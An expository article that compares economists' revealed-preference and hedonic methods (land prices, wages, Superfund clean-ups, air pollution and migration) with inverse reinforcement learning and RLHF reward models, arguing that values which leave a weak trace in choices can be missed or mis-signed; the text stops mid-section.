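# What observed choices leave out: evidence from land prices and wages, and its meaning for reward inference

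## How economists and AI researchers read values from choices

In economics, a revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what someone chose, given the options and prices that person faced. Economists use revealed preferences to estimate the money value of things that aren't sold directly, such as clean air, quiet streets or job safety, largely from rents, land prices and wages. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) similarly want computer systems to do what people want, but people can rarely write that down in full, so the researchers estimate it from how people behave or which of two outputs they prefer. Both groups need a model of how values lead to choices, and both may miss values that people hold but seldom act on.

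### Revealed preference

Economists usually contrast revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, with stated preferences, which they infer from what people say, typically in surveys about hypothetical choices. They have tended to trust purchases more than surveys because a purchase costs the buyer money.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory of demand on purchases alone. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more must like A at least as much as B. If prices change and the same shopper then buys B when A would have been cheaper, the two purchases contradict each other, because no fixed set of tastes can explain both. Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out the general result, Afriat's theorem, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. A finite list of prices and purchases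 fits some utility function (a numerical score for how much the shopper likes each basket) exactly when no chain of purchases ends in such a contradiction.

Many utility functions can fit the same purchases. If one fits, so does any rescaling that keeps the baskets in the same order, which is why Krishnamurthy prefers to estimate a set of functions instead of one. The function also covers only the goods in the baskets. A shopper may care a great deal that a distant forest stays standing, but the data include no price or quantity for the forest, so the theorem can't be used to infer how much the shopper values it.

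### How places come to have prices

It is harder to infer how much people value police protection and public parks than groceries, because a whole town shares them. In the 1950s Samuelson and Richard Musgrave argued that no market could find the right level of spending on such goods, because a sensible taxpayer would understate how much he wanted them and let his neighbours pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this was true of national governments but much less true of towns. Towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services, and a family that chooses among them, by moving or staying, reveals its demand for public goods much as a shopper does at a market.

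Tiebout used beaches as an example. Suppose lifeguards win a pay rise, which raises taxes in every town with a beach. Residents who hardly care about beaches must then decide whether a lower tax bill elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. If enough of them leave, towns employ fewer lifeguards overall, just as people buy less of a good when its price rises.

A pleasant town has only so much land, so newcomers bid up its price. Economists call this capitalisation, meaning that the value of a local feature becomes part of the price of land or housing there. In *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, Oates (1969) looked for it in 53 communities in northeastern New Jersey. After allowing for housing quality and access to New York City, he found that house values were lower where property taxes were higher, and higher where schools spent more per pupil.

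The general theory came from Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*. Rosen treated a product as a bundle of measurable characteristics. For a house these might be rooms, garden and distance from the sea. Nobody can untie the bundle and buy the sea view separately, so buyers compare whole houses, and the market settles on a price p(z) for every combination z. The hedonic price of a characteristic is the part of the price that statistical analysis attributes to it, or more exactly the slope of p as that characteristic increases. A buyer with income y has y − p(z) left for everything else, which Rosen calls x, and does best at the house where

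slope of p in characteristic i = (extra utility from a little more of i) ÷ (extra utility from one more dollar of x).

The right-hand side is the buyer's marginal willingness to pay, the most that person would give up for a little more of the characteristic. So the slope of the price curve, which economists can estimate from sales records, equals a value they can't observe directly, but only at the house the buyer chose. A family's choice of a house 200 metres from the beach reveals what a few metres more or less are worth to it, but very little about what it would pay to keep the beach from disappearing. Rosen warned that estimated hedonic prices generally carry less information than economists had supposed.

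The same reasoning works for jobs. A worker who sells labour also buys the conditions of the job. Extra pay for a worse job feature, or lower pay for a better one, is a compensating differential. *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of lecture notes by Williams (2015), explains whose tastes such a differential measures. If three equally able workers would need $500, $2,000 and $6,000 a year extra to accept a dusty workplace, and an employer needs two of them, a premium of $2,000 is enough. That premium exactly measures the second worker's dislike of dust. The first worker would have accepted $500, and the third worker's dislike could double without changing the premium.

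### Two towns

Wages and rents meet in a model that the economist Jennifer Roback published in 1982, building on earlier work by Rosen, and that economists now call the Rosen–Roback model. Workers and firms can both settle in any city. In Williams's presentation two conditions must hold everywhere at once:

V(w, r; s) = k and C(w, r; s) = 1.

Here w is the wage, r is the price of land, and s is the amount of some amenity, a nonmonetary feature of a place that people like. A disamenity is a feature they dislike. The first condition sets a worker's wellbeing, V, at the same level k in every city, because otherwise workers would move. The second sets a firm's cost of making one unit, C, equal to the unit's selling price, because otherwise firms would move. Together, the conditions determine the wage and land price at each level of the amenity.

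How an amenity's value divides between wages and rents depends on whether the amenity also affects firms. Roback assumed that workers like clean air and that it costs firms money, since they must control their pollution. A city with cleaner air must then have lower wages, while its rents could be higher or lower. Workers and firms both benefit from a climate without blizzards, so rents there must be higher, while wages could be higher or lower. The amenity is worth the extra rent a household pays plus the wages it forgoes, so an economist who looked at only one of the two markets could get the value badly wrong. Roback applied the model to the 98 largest American cities, using earnings from 1973, and estimated the price of one additional clear day at $69.55 a year for the average earner.

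In a made-up example, two towns are alike except that one is by the sea. Rent there is $2,000 a year higher and pay is $1,000 a year lower, so a person living there has $3,000 less left after rent than they would inland. If that person is indifferent between the two towns, living by the sea must be worth $3,000 a year to them.

People move between the towns until rents and wages leave someone indifferent. If living by the sea were worth $5,000 to everyone, inland residents would keep moving to the coast, pushing rents up and wages down there until the gap reached $5,000. In practice tastes differ, and the $3,000 gap reflects how much the sea is worth to the marginal mover, the person just indifferent between the towns. Someone who would pay $8,000 to live by the sea gets a $5,000 surplus that appears in no price, while someone who would pay only $500 stays inland.

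In *Urban Amenities*, Almagro (2026) defines a town's amenity value as the part of people's wellbeing that wages and rents don't explain. This residual also includes anything else that differs between towns, such as unmeasured differences in the houses or in workers' skills. Land prices alone combine even more factors. In *Metropolitan Land Values*, Albouy, Ehrlich and Shin (2017) built an index for American cities from 68,756 land sales and interpret it as the combined value of household amenities, employment and opportunities to build.

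The $3,000 is a sound estimate only under some fairly demanding conditions:

- People can move freely. Tiebout assumed full mobility, and even had his residents live on dividends so that no job could hold them in place. Roback set the cost of moving at zero, an assumption that Krupka and Donaldson, in *Wages, Rents and Heterogeneous Moving Costs*, relax.
- They know what they are choosing between. If newcomers have not heard that the air is better at the seaside, they will not bid for it.
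- The options vary enough. Tiebout wanted a large number of towns and Rosen an almost unbroken range of products. Someone who would like the sea and a small flat can show it only if the seaside has small flats.
- The market is competitive, so that no single buyer or seller can set the price, and prices move until supply meets demand. A legal ceiling on seaside rents would hide part of the $2,000.
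- People must live in the town to enjoy what it offers. Tiebout ruled out services that spill over from one community to the next. Day-trippers may love the beach as much as any resident, but they pay no rent there.

Tiebout acknowledged that real people have neither perfect knowledge nor perfect mobility. The conditions in his model are useful here mainly as a list of possible causes to check when an estimate seems wrong.

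### Reward functions

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economics as an "inference culture", which aims to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which aims to act in it. Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, usually called an agent, by letting it try actions and strengthening those that bring reward. The reward is set by a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions and so represents what the designers want. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually taken the reward function as given and looked for good behaviour. Economists have done roughly the reverse, starting from observed behaviour and inferring what people value.

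The reward function for a video game is easy to specify because the game keeps score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no score. The goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done, and somebody has to convey it to the machine.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to infer values from choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. The observer starts with a description of the possible situations, the actions available in each, and where each action is likely to lead. The observer watches an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's action in every situation does at least as well as any alternative, counting both immediate and future rewards. Each alternative the expert passed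 over gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy. Suppose a woman walks to work by a road that takes four minutes longer than the path across a muddy field. If each minute of walking reduces her reward by one point, and she is choosing the best route, then crossing the mud must reduce it by at least four points, but could reduce it by forty. Usually many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities.

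Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) closely resembles revealed preference analysis, and some researchers have drawn the link themselves. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the two similar in spirit and add that revealed preference analysis has made little use of IRL. Krishnamurthy goes further and uses Afriat's theorem as a method of IRL, applying it to a radar that adapts its beam to what it detects. An observer varies the conditions the radar faces, much as prices vary in an economist's data, and tests whether the radar's responses are consistent with maximising any utility function.

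IRL needs someone who can do the task well, and sometimes nobody can. But people can often judge work they could not produce. Leike and colleagues made this an explicit assumption of their approach, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained the agent on the answers. RLHF for chatbots works in much the same way. A language model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement during training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the fitting as adjusting the scores until the win rates they predict match those in the human data. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers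 score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. The human judgements must therefore contain everything the developers want the reward model to know about people's wishes, unless the developers add it in another way.

### The choice rule that both fields use

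Real choices are noisier than the seaside example allows. Taken literally, as Almagro notes, the Rosen–Roback model has workers respond at once and in full to any change in pay or rent. The standard repair adds a personal element to each person's valuation of each town, such as family nearby or a dislike of gulls. The analyst cannot see it and treats it as random, so the model now predicts only the probability that someone chooses a given town. Under a common assumption about how the random elements vary, the probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function. Written out for an option a among several,

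P(a) = exp(β·v(a)) ÷ [exp(β·v(a)) + exp(β·v(b)) + exp(β·v(c)) + …].

Here v(a) is the value of option a, and β ≥ 0 measures how strongly choices respond to differences in value. When β is zero, people are equally likely to choose any option. As β grows, they choose the best option more often.

When there are only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·v(a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−β·(v(a) − v(b)))].

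With β set to 1 and "reward" in place of "value", this is the Bradley–Terry rule, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as the foundational preference model for RLHF. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a version of it as underpinning modern RLHF. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-reward answer a 73 percent chance, and a three-point gap gives it a 95 percent chance.

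Economists use the same rule and call the two-option case a binary logit. In Princeton's *Place-based Policies*, a lecture for a graduate course in public finance, the rule describes how people choose a city. A number s measures the strength of their personal attachments to places, and β is 1/s. When s is zero, workers move for any difference in wages, rents or amenities, however small, as in the original Rosen–Roback model. Rolland and colleagues study experts who maximise reward but also like to vary their actions, with a weight λ on variety. Their equations imply the same exponential rule for each action, where "value" includes the rewards expected later and β is 1/λ. We can infer from the mathematics that a rent study and a chatbot's reward model can use the same formula.

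In both fields' models, choices depend only on differences in value. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no probability, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such a model therefore leaves the absolute level of reward open. The scale is also open, since doubling every value and halving β changes no probability either. Economists can measure values in dollars, because wages and rents are in dollars, by asking how large a pay rise would shift people's choices as much as the sea does. A person who compares two chatbot answers pays for neither, so an ordinary comparison provides no such unit.

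Statisticians in both fields also often break a value into parts. A hedonic study estimates a separate price for each characteristic of a house. *From Weights to Words* models an answer's value as a weighted sum of its features and uses the difference between two answers' features to predict which one a person will pick. If both answers have the same amount of a feature, that feature cancels out, and the pair gives no evidence about how much the person cares about it.

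### When a value leaves too weak a trace

All of these methods infer a value from its behavioural trace, which is the change the value produces in observable choices. For both rents and reward models, the question is when a real value leaves a trace too weak for these methods to detect.

The choice rule itself gives part of the answer. Suppose one option offers a little more of some good feature than another, and call the extra amount d and the value of each unit u. For small differences, the feature raises the probability of choosing that option by about

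β × p × (1 − p) × u × d,

where p is the probability without it. The value u can be large and the product still close to zero. That happens when the options hardly differ in the feature (d is small), or when other considerations have already settled the choice (p is near 0 or 1). It also happens when choices respond weakly to value in general (β is small). Ignorance works like a small d, since a difference that nobody has noticed cannot sway anyone. The woman on her way to work shows the extreme case. If the dry road were also the shortest, she would take it every day whether she hated mud or rather enjoyed it.

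A larger sample can reveal a preference that affects choices only slightly, but a preference that doesn't affect them at all requires a different remedy. In the two-town example, if people are evenly split between the towns and their personal attachments are strong, with s equal to $10,000, a new seaside park worth $300 a year to everyone would raise the share choosing the seaside by about three-quarters of a percentage point. In a sample of 1,000 households, chance typically moves that share by 1.6 points, so the park's effect would be undetectable. With 100,000 households, the typical error falls to about 0.16 points and the effect is clear. But if both towns built the same park, no sample would be large enough to reveal its value, because the park wouldn't affect where anyone lived.

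Suppose the sea is worth $3,000 to the marginal mover. An economist might estimate its value too low, at $1,200 say, because many of the people choosing between the towns know little about the coast. That estimate still has the right sign, and a better model of what people know might correct it. The economist might also miss the value entirely, because a value that affects no choice in the data adds nothing to any price. It can then be recovered only from other evidence, such as a survey, a vote or a different choice.

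The estimate might also have the wrong sign. Suppose abler workers tend to settle by the sea, and their ability earns them $5,000 a year more than the average inland worker would get in the same job. Seaside pay is $1,000 lower for equally able workers, but an economist who cannot observe ability finds that it is $4,000 higher. Subtracting that $4,000 from the $2,000 of extra rent gives the sea a value of minus $2,000, as if employers had to pay people extra to live near it. A reward model can make a similar error. Suppose the candid answers in a set of comparisons also happened to be the badly written ones, and the model had no good measure of writing quality. It could fit the raters' choices by giving candour a negative weight, even though every rater valued it. Training on that reward would then make the chatbot less candid.

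## Hazardous waste clean-ups and how fully house prices record them

A toxic waste dump should noticeably lower the price of nearby houses, since people fear it and can live elsewhere. The United States has spent heavily on cleaning up such dumps through Superfund, a federal programme that Congress created in 1980 after investigators found dangerous chemicals in the soil and air at Love Canal, New York. Economists have used the programme to test whether clean-ups raise the value of nearby homes. Their answers differ widely, partly because they measured over different distances and compared different stages of a clean-up.

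### Sites that just missed the list

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund and keeps a National Priorities List of sites that qualify for the programme's long-term clean-ups. In *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, Greenstone and Gallagher (2005) put the average cost of a clean-up at $43 million and asked whether local homes gained that much in value.

They began with the conventional comparison between places with a listed site and the rest of the country. House prices within three miles of a listed site grew 10.6 percent more between 1980 and 2000, which would more than cover the cost of the clean-ups. But the two groups of places differed on 22 of 26 characteristics, including income and the share of mobile homes. Most of the estimated gains were also larger over the three-mile circle than in the site's own census tract (an area of about 4,000 people), which is odd because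 the typical site covers only about 30 acres.

The EPA's limited budget made a better comparison possible. By 1982 the agency had cut some 14,700 candidate sites to 690, but it planned to list only 400. It scored each site's danger from 0 to 100, and a score of 28.5 separated the 400th site from the 401st. The agency set this cutoff after scoring the sites, so probably no one had adjusted a score to get a favoured site listed. The scores were also crude, and the EPA regarded sites within four points of each other as equally risky. A site that scored 27 was therefore probably about as dangerous as one that scored 30, but only the second qualified for a clean-up. Comparing cases just above and below a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design.

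Greenstone and Gallagher had price data for the areas around 487 sites, 227 of which scored within 12 points of the cutoff. They used only the differences in listing that the original scores predicted, because the EPA later rescored some sites, perhaps in response to residents' complaints. In a site's own tract, the estimated price increase from listing ranged from 0.7 to 4.7 percent, depending on the statistical controls, but no estimate was clearly different from zero. Within two and three miles of a site, most of the preferred estimates were slightly negative and the largest was 2.3 percent. Homes within two miles of a site were worth $311 million in total, so they would have had to gain 13.8 percent to cover the cost.

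Rents hardly changed either, and they were no higher even around sites where the clean-up was complete. Unlike a house price, which includes the buyer's guess about when the work will finish, a rent is the price of living there now. Greenstone and Gallagher also checked whether state or local governments had done similar clean-ups at the sites the EPA rejected. They found no sign of any clean-up at about 60 percent of those sites, and average spending of only about $3 million at the others. They thought it most likely that people living near the sites did not much value the clean-ups, or had little reason to believe that the work made them safer.

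### Looking inside the census tract

Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013), in *Does cleanup of hazardous waste sites raise housing values?*, found much larger gains. They examined the whole range of house values in each tract, not only the median. Clean-up raised values by 24.4 percent at the 10th percentile, 20.8 percent at the median and 18.7 percent at the 90th percentile, although the differences between these figures were not statistically significant. Using restricted census data on individual blocks, they estimated a 14.7 percent rise in median values.

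Cheaper homes probably gained more because they stood closer to the waste. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins checked this with sales records in an earlier draft, *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?* (2011). In Boston, homes in the cheapest tenth of their tract were 29 percent more likely than the average home to have a Superfund site within a kilometre.

An average over a wide area can easily miss such a local gain. Suppose a tract has 1,000 homes. The cheapest 100, worth $100,000 each, stand beside the dump, and the clean-up adds 20 percent to their value. The other 900 are worth $250,000 each and gain nothing. The owners beside the dump gain $2 million in total, but the median home is still worth $250,000, and the average rises from $235,000 to $237,000, or less than 1 percent. Multiplying that average gain by 1,000 homes would give the right total, but a change so small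 is hard to detect among everything else that moves house prices over ten or twenty years.

The same dilution happens as the circle widens. A circle with a three-mile radius has about 23 times the area of one with a one-kilometre radius. If similar homes were spread evenly across both, a 20 percent rise confined to the inner circle would average under 1 percent over the outer one. When Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins widened their search from three kilometres to five in the draft, their estimates either fell by about half or lost statistical significance.

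Averaging can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins also found a large rise at the tract median, and Greenstone and Gallagher reported similar results when they used mean prices instead of medians. The two teams also measured different events. Greenstone and Gallagher estimated the effect of putting a site on the list, which may lower prices by confirming that the contamination is serious or raise them by promising a clean-up. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins estimated the effect of taking a site off the list once the work was done, which is closer to what a resident would call a clean-up. But no cutoff determined which sites finished first, so they compared each neighbourhood with itself over time. This method removes only the differences between neighbourhoods that stay constant.

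The draft also includes a direct test on sites that both teams had studied. Greenstone and Gallagher's method again showed no effect of listing, although the original scores predicted listing only weakly in this smaller sample. With their own method, Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins found gains of about 13 percent at the 10th and 20th percentiles of house values, just short of statistical significance, and no significant effect at higher percentiles. The estimates from their most closely matched sample of tracts also lost significance once they allowed for unexplained price movements to be similar across a county.

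*Valuing the Benefits of Superfund Site Remediation* (Gamper-Rabindran, Mastromonaco and Timmins, 2011) followed homes that sold more than once and found price gains in northern New Jersey but no detectable gains in Los Angeles, Boston or south-western Connecticut. Yet cheap homes clustered around the sites most strongly in Boston and Connecticut, and least in northern New Jersey. The evidence for a local effect is stronger for another federal programme, which manages clean-ups at more than 3,500 sites. Cassidy, Hill and Ma (2022) found that its clean-ups raised nearby house prices, mainly among cheaper homes.

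Clean-ups probably raise the value of the nearest homes in at least some markets, and Greenstone and Gallagher's circles were probably too wide to show it. Whether the gains cover the cost depends heavily on how far from the site they extend. The homes in a site's own tract were worth $71 million on average, so a 14.7 percent rise there would add about $10 million. The same rise across every home within two miles would add about $46 million, slightly more than the average clean-up cost.

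### Why a price rise can differ from what people would pay

Even a perfectly measured price rise may not equal what residents would pay for a clean-up, because people can move in response. Suppose a clean-up raises the rent on a flat by $1,000 a year. The current tenant chose the area because it was cheap, and cleaner ground is worth only $400 a year to her. She would be $600 a year worse off if she stayed, so she leaves, and a family who would pay $1,500 a year for the cleaner ground moves in.

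In Greenstone and Gallagher's theoretical model, moving is free and clean-ups don't affect prices elsewhere. A tenant who leaves after a clean-up can therefore find a similar flat at her old rent, and the newcomers who replace her could already have rented somewhere equally clean for what they now pay, so the landowners near the site collect the whole gain. In practice moving is costly, so a tenant who has to leave can lose from a clean-up that raises the total value of property. The available data show little of this turnover. Greenstone and Gallagher found no clear change in the income, education or age of people near listed sites, and Cassidy and colleagues found only fairly weak evidence of re-sorting. But census data don't measure how much people mind hazardous waste, so households that look identical in the data could still differ in this respect.

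A large clean-up programme may also change the premium buyers pay for a clean neighbourhood. Suppose a region has many dumps, and a home in a clean neighbourhood costs $30,000 more than the same home beside a dump. If the government cleans up half the dumps, clean neighbourhoods become less scarce and the premium might fall to $20,000. An economist who compares price growth around the cleaned and uncleaned dumps will then find a gain of $20,000, which is the new premium rather than the original $30,000.

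That number is still informative. Banzhaf's *Panel Data Hedonics* shows that before-and-after comparisons of this kind measure a movement along the new price schedule, and that the result is a lower bound on the benefit. The benefit here is the amount of money that would have done people as much good as the improvement. The intuition comes from revealed preference. A household that buys beside a cleaned dump could have bought the same house beside an uncleaned one and kept $20,000, so it must value the cleaner ground at $20,000 or more.

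For Superfund, the shift in prices is probably small. Greenstone and Gallagher noted that completed clean-ups were in only 624 of the country's 65,443 census tracts. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins contrasted a single clean-up with a policy that changes a large share of the schools in a district, for which the assumption of a fixed price schedule would be much harder to defend.

New building can also keep prices down. If there is plenty of land near a cleaned site and builders can put up homes at constant cost, more people move in and prices stay where they were. The new residents get a cleaner neighbourhood without paying extra for it, but an economist who looked only at prices would conclude that nobody cared about the clean-up. Greenstone and Gallagher therefore also counted homes and residents, and found no clear increase in either. Prices also didn't respond more in the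 most densely populated tracts, where there is less room to build. So new building probably doesn't explain why they found so little effect on prices.

### A fixed price of entry

Estimates can also go wrong because of how a neighbourhood's advantages enter the price of a home. Economists commonly assume that a better neighbourhood adds the same percentage to every home in it, so that a house costing twice as much carries twice the premium. Banzhaf and Mangum (2026), in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff*, argue that part of the premium is often a fixed sum, which they call a ticket. In its simplest form, their price for a home of size h is

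p(h) = α + β × h,

where α is the ticket and β is the price per unit of housing. A gym that charges a joining fee and then a fee per visit prices its services in the same way.

Tickets can't last where developers may divide land freely. If α were positive, two small plots would sell for more than one plot of their combined size, because the price of each would include a ticket. Developers would keep splitting plots until the ticket disappeared. Zoning that limits the number of homes prevents this, so permission to have a home there has its own price. When the neighbourhood improves, more households compete for the same number of homes, which usually raises the ticket.

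To test the theory, Banzhaf and Mangum used 17.3 million sales of single-family homes between 2005 and 2012 in more than 140 American metropolitan areas. They ranked neighbourhoods on an index of school test scores, distance from the city centre, ozone pollution and the number of Superfund sites within five kilometres. A median-sized home cost $40,200 more in a neighbourhood at the 75th percentile of this index than in one at the 25th. The ticket accounted for $31,100 of that difference, or 77 percent. In cities with markedly stricter zoning, the ticket was $42,200.

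Nobody sells a home of zero size, so Banzhaf and Mangum can't observe a ticket directly and instead infer it from how prices vary with size. On average, the ticket made up 28 to 80 percent of the house price, depending on how they measured the amount of housing. The link with zoning is firmer, because amenities raised tickets more in strictly zoned cities under all five measures.

An example shows what goes wrong when an economist ignores the ticket. Suppose housing costs $100 per square foot with no ticket in an ordinary neighbourhood, and $110 per square foot plus a $30,000 ticket in a better one. The last column of the table applies a single 25 percent premium, chosen so that the total across the three homes is right.

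| Size (square feet) | Ordinary neighbourhood | Better neighbourhood | Premium paid | Premium at a flat 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| 2,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |

The buyer of the smallest home paid $40,000 to live in the better neighbourhood, but the flat percentage implies only $25,000. It wrongly adds the missing $15,000 to the estimated value for the buyer of the largest home. An economist who looked only at the price of an additional square foot would be even further off, because that price is just $10 higher in the better neighbourhood. That difference implies a premium of $10,000 for the smallest home and leaves out the ticket.

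In real data the error can be much smaller. Banzhaf and Mangum estimated what buyers paid for a one-standard-deviation improvement in a school's test scores. For a home at the 25th percentile of size, the standard method gave an average of about $6,100 and one of their two-part methods about $6,500. The choice of method matters more for estimates of who benefits. When they simulated an improvement in schools with below-average scores, smaller homes in the median city received 51 percent of the added value under the standard method, and 58 or 63 percent under their two versions of the two-part price.

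Tickets may also have contributed to the pattern around Superfund sites. A clean-up that added a flat $20,000 to every home would raise the price of a $100,000 home by 20 percent and that of a $400,000 home by 5 percent. The percentage increases that Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins found shrink much more gradually than this as homes get more expensive, so a ticket is unlikely to be the main explanation.

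### Households on either side of the price

Suppose an economist has dealt with all these problems and finds that homes beside a cleaned site sell for $20,000 more than identical homes beside an uncleaned one. That figure is good evidence only of what the marginal buyer would pay for the clean-up. Parents of small children might have paid $60,000, and someone who thinks the danger was exaggerated might have paid only $2,000.

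Greenstone and Gallagher noted that residents near the sites they studied may be willing to pay little to avoid hazardous waste, even if the average for the whole population is substantial, because people who mind it more have chosen to live elsewhere. Some of those people may still benefit from a clean-up, for example if it protects groundwater they use, but they don't have to buy a house near the site to get that benefit.

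## Clean air, the cost of moving and what residents know

A family that dislikes living near a waste dump can often move a few miles away. Polluted air usually covers a whole city, so escaping it may mean leaving a job, friends and relatives. Many people who would pay for cleaner air therefore stay where they are, and others stay because they don't know how bad their air is. Economists have measured the first effect mainly in the United States and the second in China.

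### How a $900 benefit becomes a $300 price

Suppose everyone in a smoky town would pay $900 a year for the air in a cleaner town, and the two towns are otherwise identical. If moving were free, rents in the cleaner town would end up $900 a year higher. Now suppose that living away from home is as bad as losing $600 a year, mainly because people miss their families. Someone who moves gains $900 worth of clean air, loses $600 and also pays the extra rent, so the move is worthwhile only if

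900 − 600 − extra rent > 0.

Once the extra rent reaches $300, nobody else wants to come and rents stop rising. An economist who assumes that moving is free will conclude that clean air is worth $300 a year, a third of its real value.

The size of the error depends on how the cost of moving compares with the benefit. If the clean air were worth $3,000 a year, the extra rent would be $2,400, or 80 percent of the value. If it were worth $500, nobody would move for it even at equal rents, so it would have no effect on prices.

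The example assumes that everyone starts in the smoky town. People who grew up in the cleaner town would lose both the clean air and their home by leaving, so they would stay even if rent were up to $1,500 higher there than in the smoky town. The extra rent will be near $300 if the cleaner town has more homes than its natives can fill, and near $1,500 if it has too few homes for its natives. Moving costs therefore make rents understate the value of clean air mainly where cleaner places have to attract newcomers.

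### Air pollution in 242 American cities

Americans tend to live near where they were born. In *Migration and Hedonic Valuation*, Bayer, Keohane and Timmins (2006) divided the country into nine regions and found that 58 to 79 percent of the household heads born in each region still lived there in 2000. The conventional hedonic method assumes that people move freely, so they modelled the choice of city directly.

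The study used census records for 10,000 household heads under 35 in 1990 and another 10,000 in 2000, living in 242 metropolitan areas. Its model uses the exponential choice rule that economists and AI researchers both use. A city's value to a household depends on what the household could earn there, a score for the city that is the same for all households, and a penalty for distance from the household head's birthplace. The penalty increases if the city is outside the head's state of birth, again if it is outside the surrounding region, and again if it is outside the wider quarter of the country. Leaving the state accounts for two-thirds of the largest penalty.

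A city's score measures how attractive it is after the model accounts for income and distance from home. Bayer and colleagues adjusted the scores for housing costs and examined how they changed over the decade as pollution rose or fell. But a booming city attracts people and also tends to produce more pollution, which could hide how much dirty air reduces its appeal. They therefore used only the changes in pollution that came from sources more than 80 kilometres away. Economists call such a variable an instrument because it shifts the cause they are studying but isn't tied to the other influences on the outcome.

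They traced the distant pollution with a model that links nearly 6,000 sources to the air in 3,080 counties. One of the largest contributors to pollution in Raleigh, North Carolina, was a coal-fired power station almost 800 kilometres away in Tennessee. Within each region, pollution from distant sources was almost uncorrelated with local employment, income or the number of factories.

Bayer and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $149 to $185 a year, in 1982–84 dollars, to reduce PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across) by one microgram per cubic metre. The conventional hedonic method gave $55 with the same data and instrumental variable. By these estimates, house prices reflected about a third of the value of the cleaner air.

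Moving costs probably explain much of this difference, but the comparison can't show that they explain all of it, because the choice model also uses the number of people living in each city, while the conventional method uses only prices and incomes. A more direct test would be to run the choice model again with the penalty set to zero. Bayer and colleagues inferred the penalty from the fact that people stay near their birthplace, so besides moving costs it includes anything else that keeps them there, such as not knowing what other cities are like.

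They expected the error to be smaller when people choose between neighbourhoods in the same city, since a family can change neighbourhood without leaving its jobs and relatives. Moving costs are therefore less likely to distort estimates for hazardous waste clean-ups than estimates for citywide air quality.

### China's registration system

Chinese law makes moving harder. Every household has a registration, or hukou, in a particular place, and people who move to another city without obtaining a local hukou don't get equal access to its public schools and medical care. In *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air in China*, Freeman, Liang and colleagues (2017) reported that about 5.5 percent of the population left their hukou location for a new city each year between 2005 and 2015. They contrasted this with the 18 percent of Americans who change address each year, although that figure includes people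 who only move across town.

Freeman and colleagues applied a similar choice model to 61,536 households in 285 Chinese cities, using 2005 census data. Their moving penalty depended on distance and also on the type of city, because a local hukou is hardest to get in Beijing and Shanghai. Those cities also offer migrants the most work, so the part of the penalty based on city type combines a legal barrier with an economic attraction.

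The conventional hedonic method gave cleaner air a negative value, which implies that people would pay for more pollution. Under the choice model, the median household would pay $21.70 for a one-unit reduction in PM2.5 (particles less than 2.5 micrometres across), or $8.83 billion in total for China's 407 million households. These results suggest that barriers to moving were one reason earlier studies found very low values for clean air in developing countries.

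### When China published its pollution data

A choice model that allows for moving costs can still underestimate the value of clean air if people don't know how polluted their air is. In 2005 China's official air pollution index left out PM2.5, even though these fine particles are more dangerous than larger ones. Even in 2012 only 120 cities published the index, and some local governments manipulated the figures. On badly polluted days people often mistook smog for fog.

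The central government then began publishing PM2.5 readings in real time. It started with 74 cities by December 2012, then added 116 by October 2013 and the remaining 177 by November 2014. In *Information, Migration, and the Value of Clean Air*, Gao, Song and Timmins (2023) found that migration became much more responsive to pollution after the disclosure. The hedonic price of avoiding one unit of PM2.5 rose from 171 to 336 yuan.

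An earlier version of the study, *The Role of Information in the Rosen-Roback Framework* (2021), sets out the method in detail. Gao, Song and Timmins used 34,731 survey records of people's incomes in 2011, 2013 and 2015, and adjusted the incomes for local housing costs. They measured pollution by satellite, so they had comparable figures from before and after the disclosure. Without its control variables, their equation was

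log(adjusted income) = a × PM2.5 + b × PM2.5 × D + c × D,

where D is 1 if the city's readings were public and 0 if they were not. The number a shows how much more people earned, before disclosure, for each additional unit of pollution they put up with. The number b shows how much that compensation rose once they could see the readings. The estimates were 0.0086 for a and 0.0083 for b, which at the median income come to 171 yuan and a further 165. The estimate for c was −0.35. Together with b, it implies that adjusted incomes fell in cities with less than about 42 units of PM2.5 and rose in dirtier ones, as they should if people were learning which cities to avoid.

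To separate the effect of pollution from that of a busy local economy, Gao and colleagues used an instrument based on large coal-fired power stations 50 to 300 kilometres from a city, and on how directly the prevailing wind blew from them towards the city. When they reversed the wind direction in the data, they no longer found an effect of pollution with this instrument.

Several checks suggest that the disclosure itself caused the rise in price:

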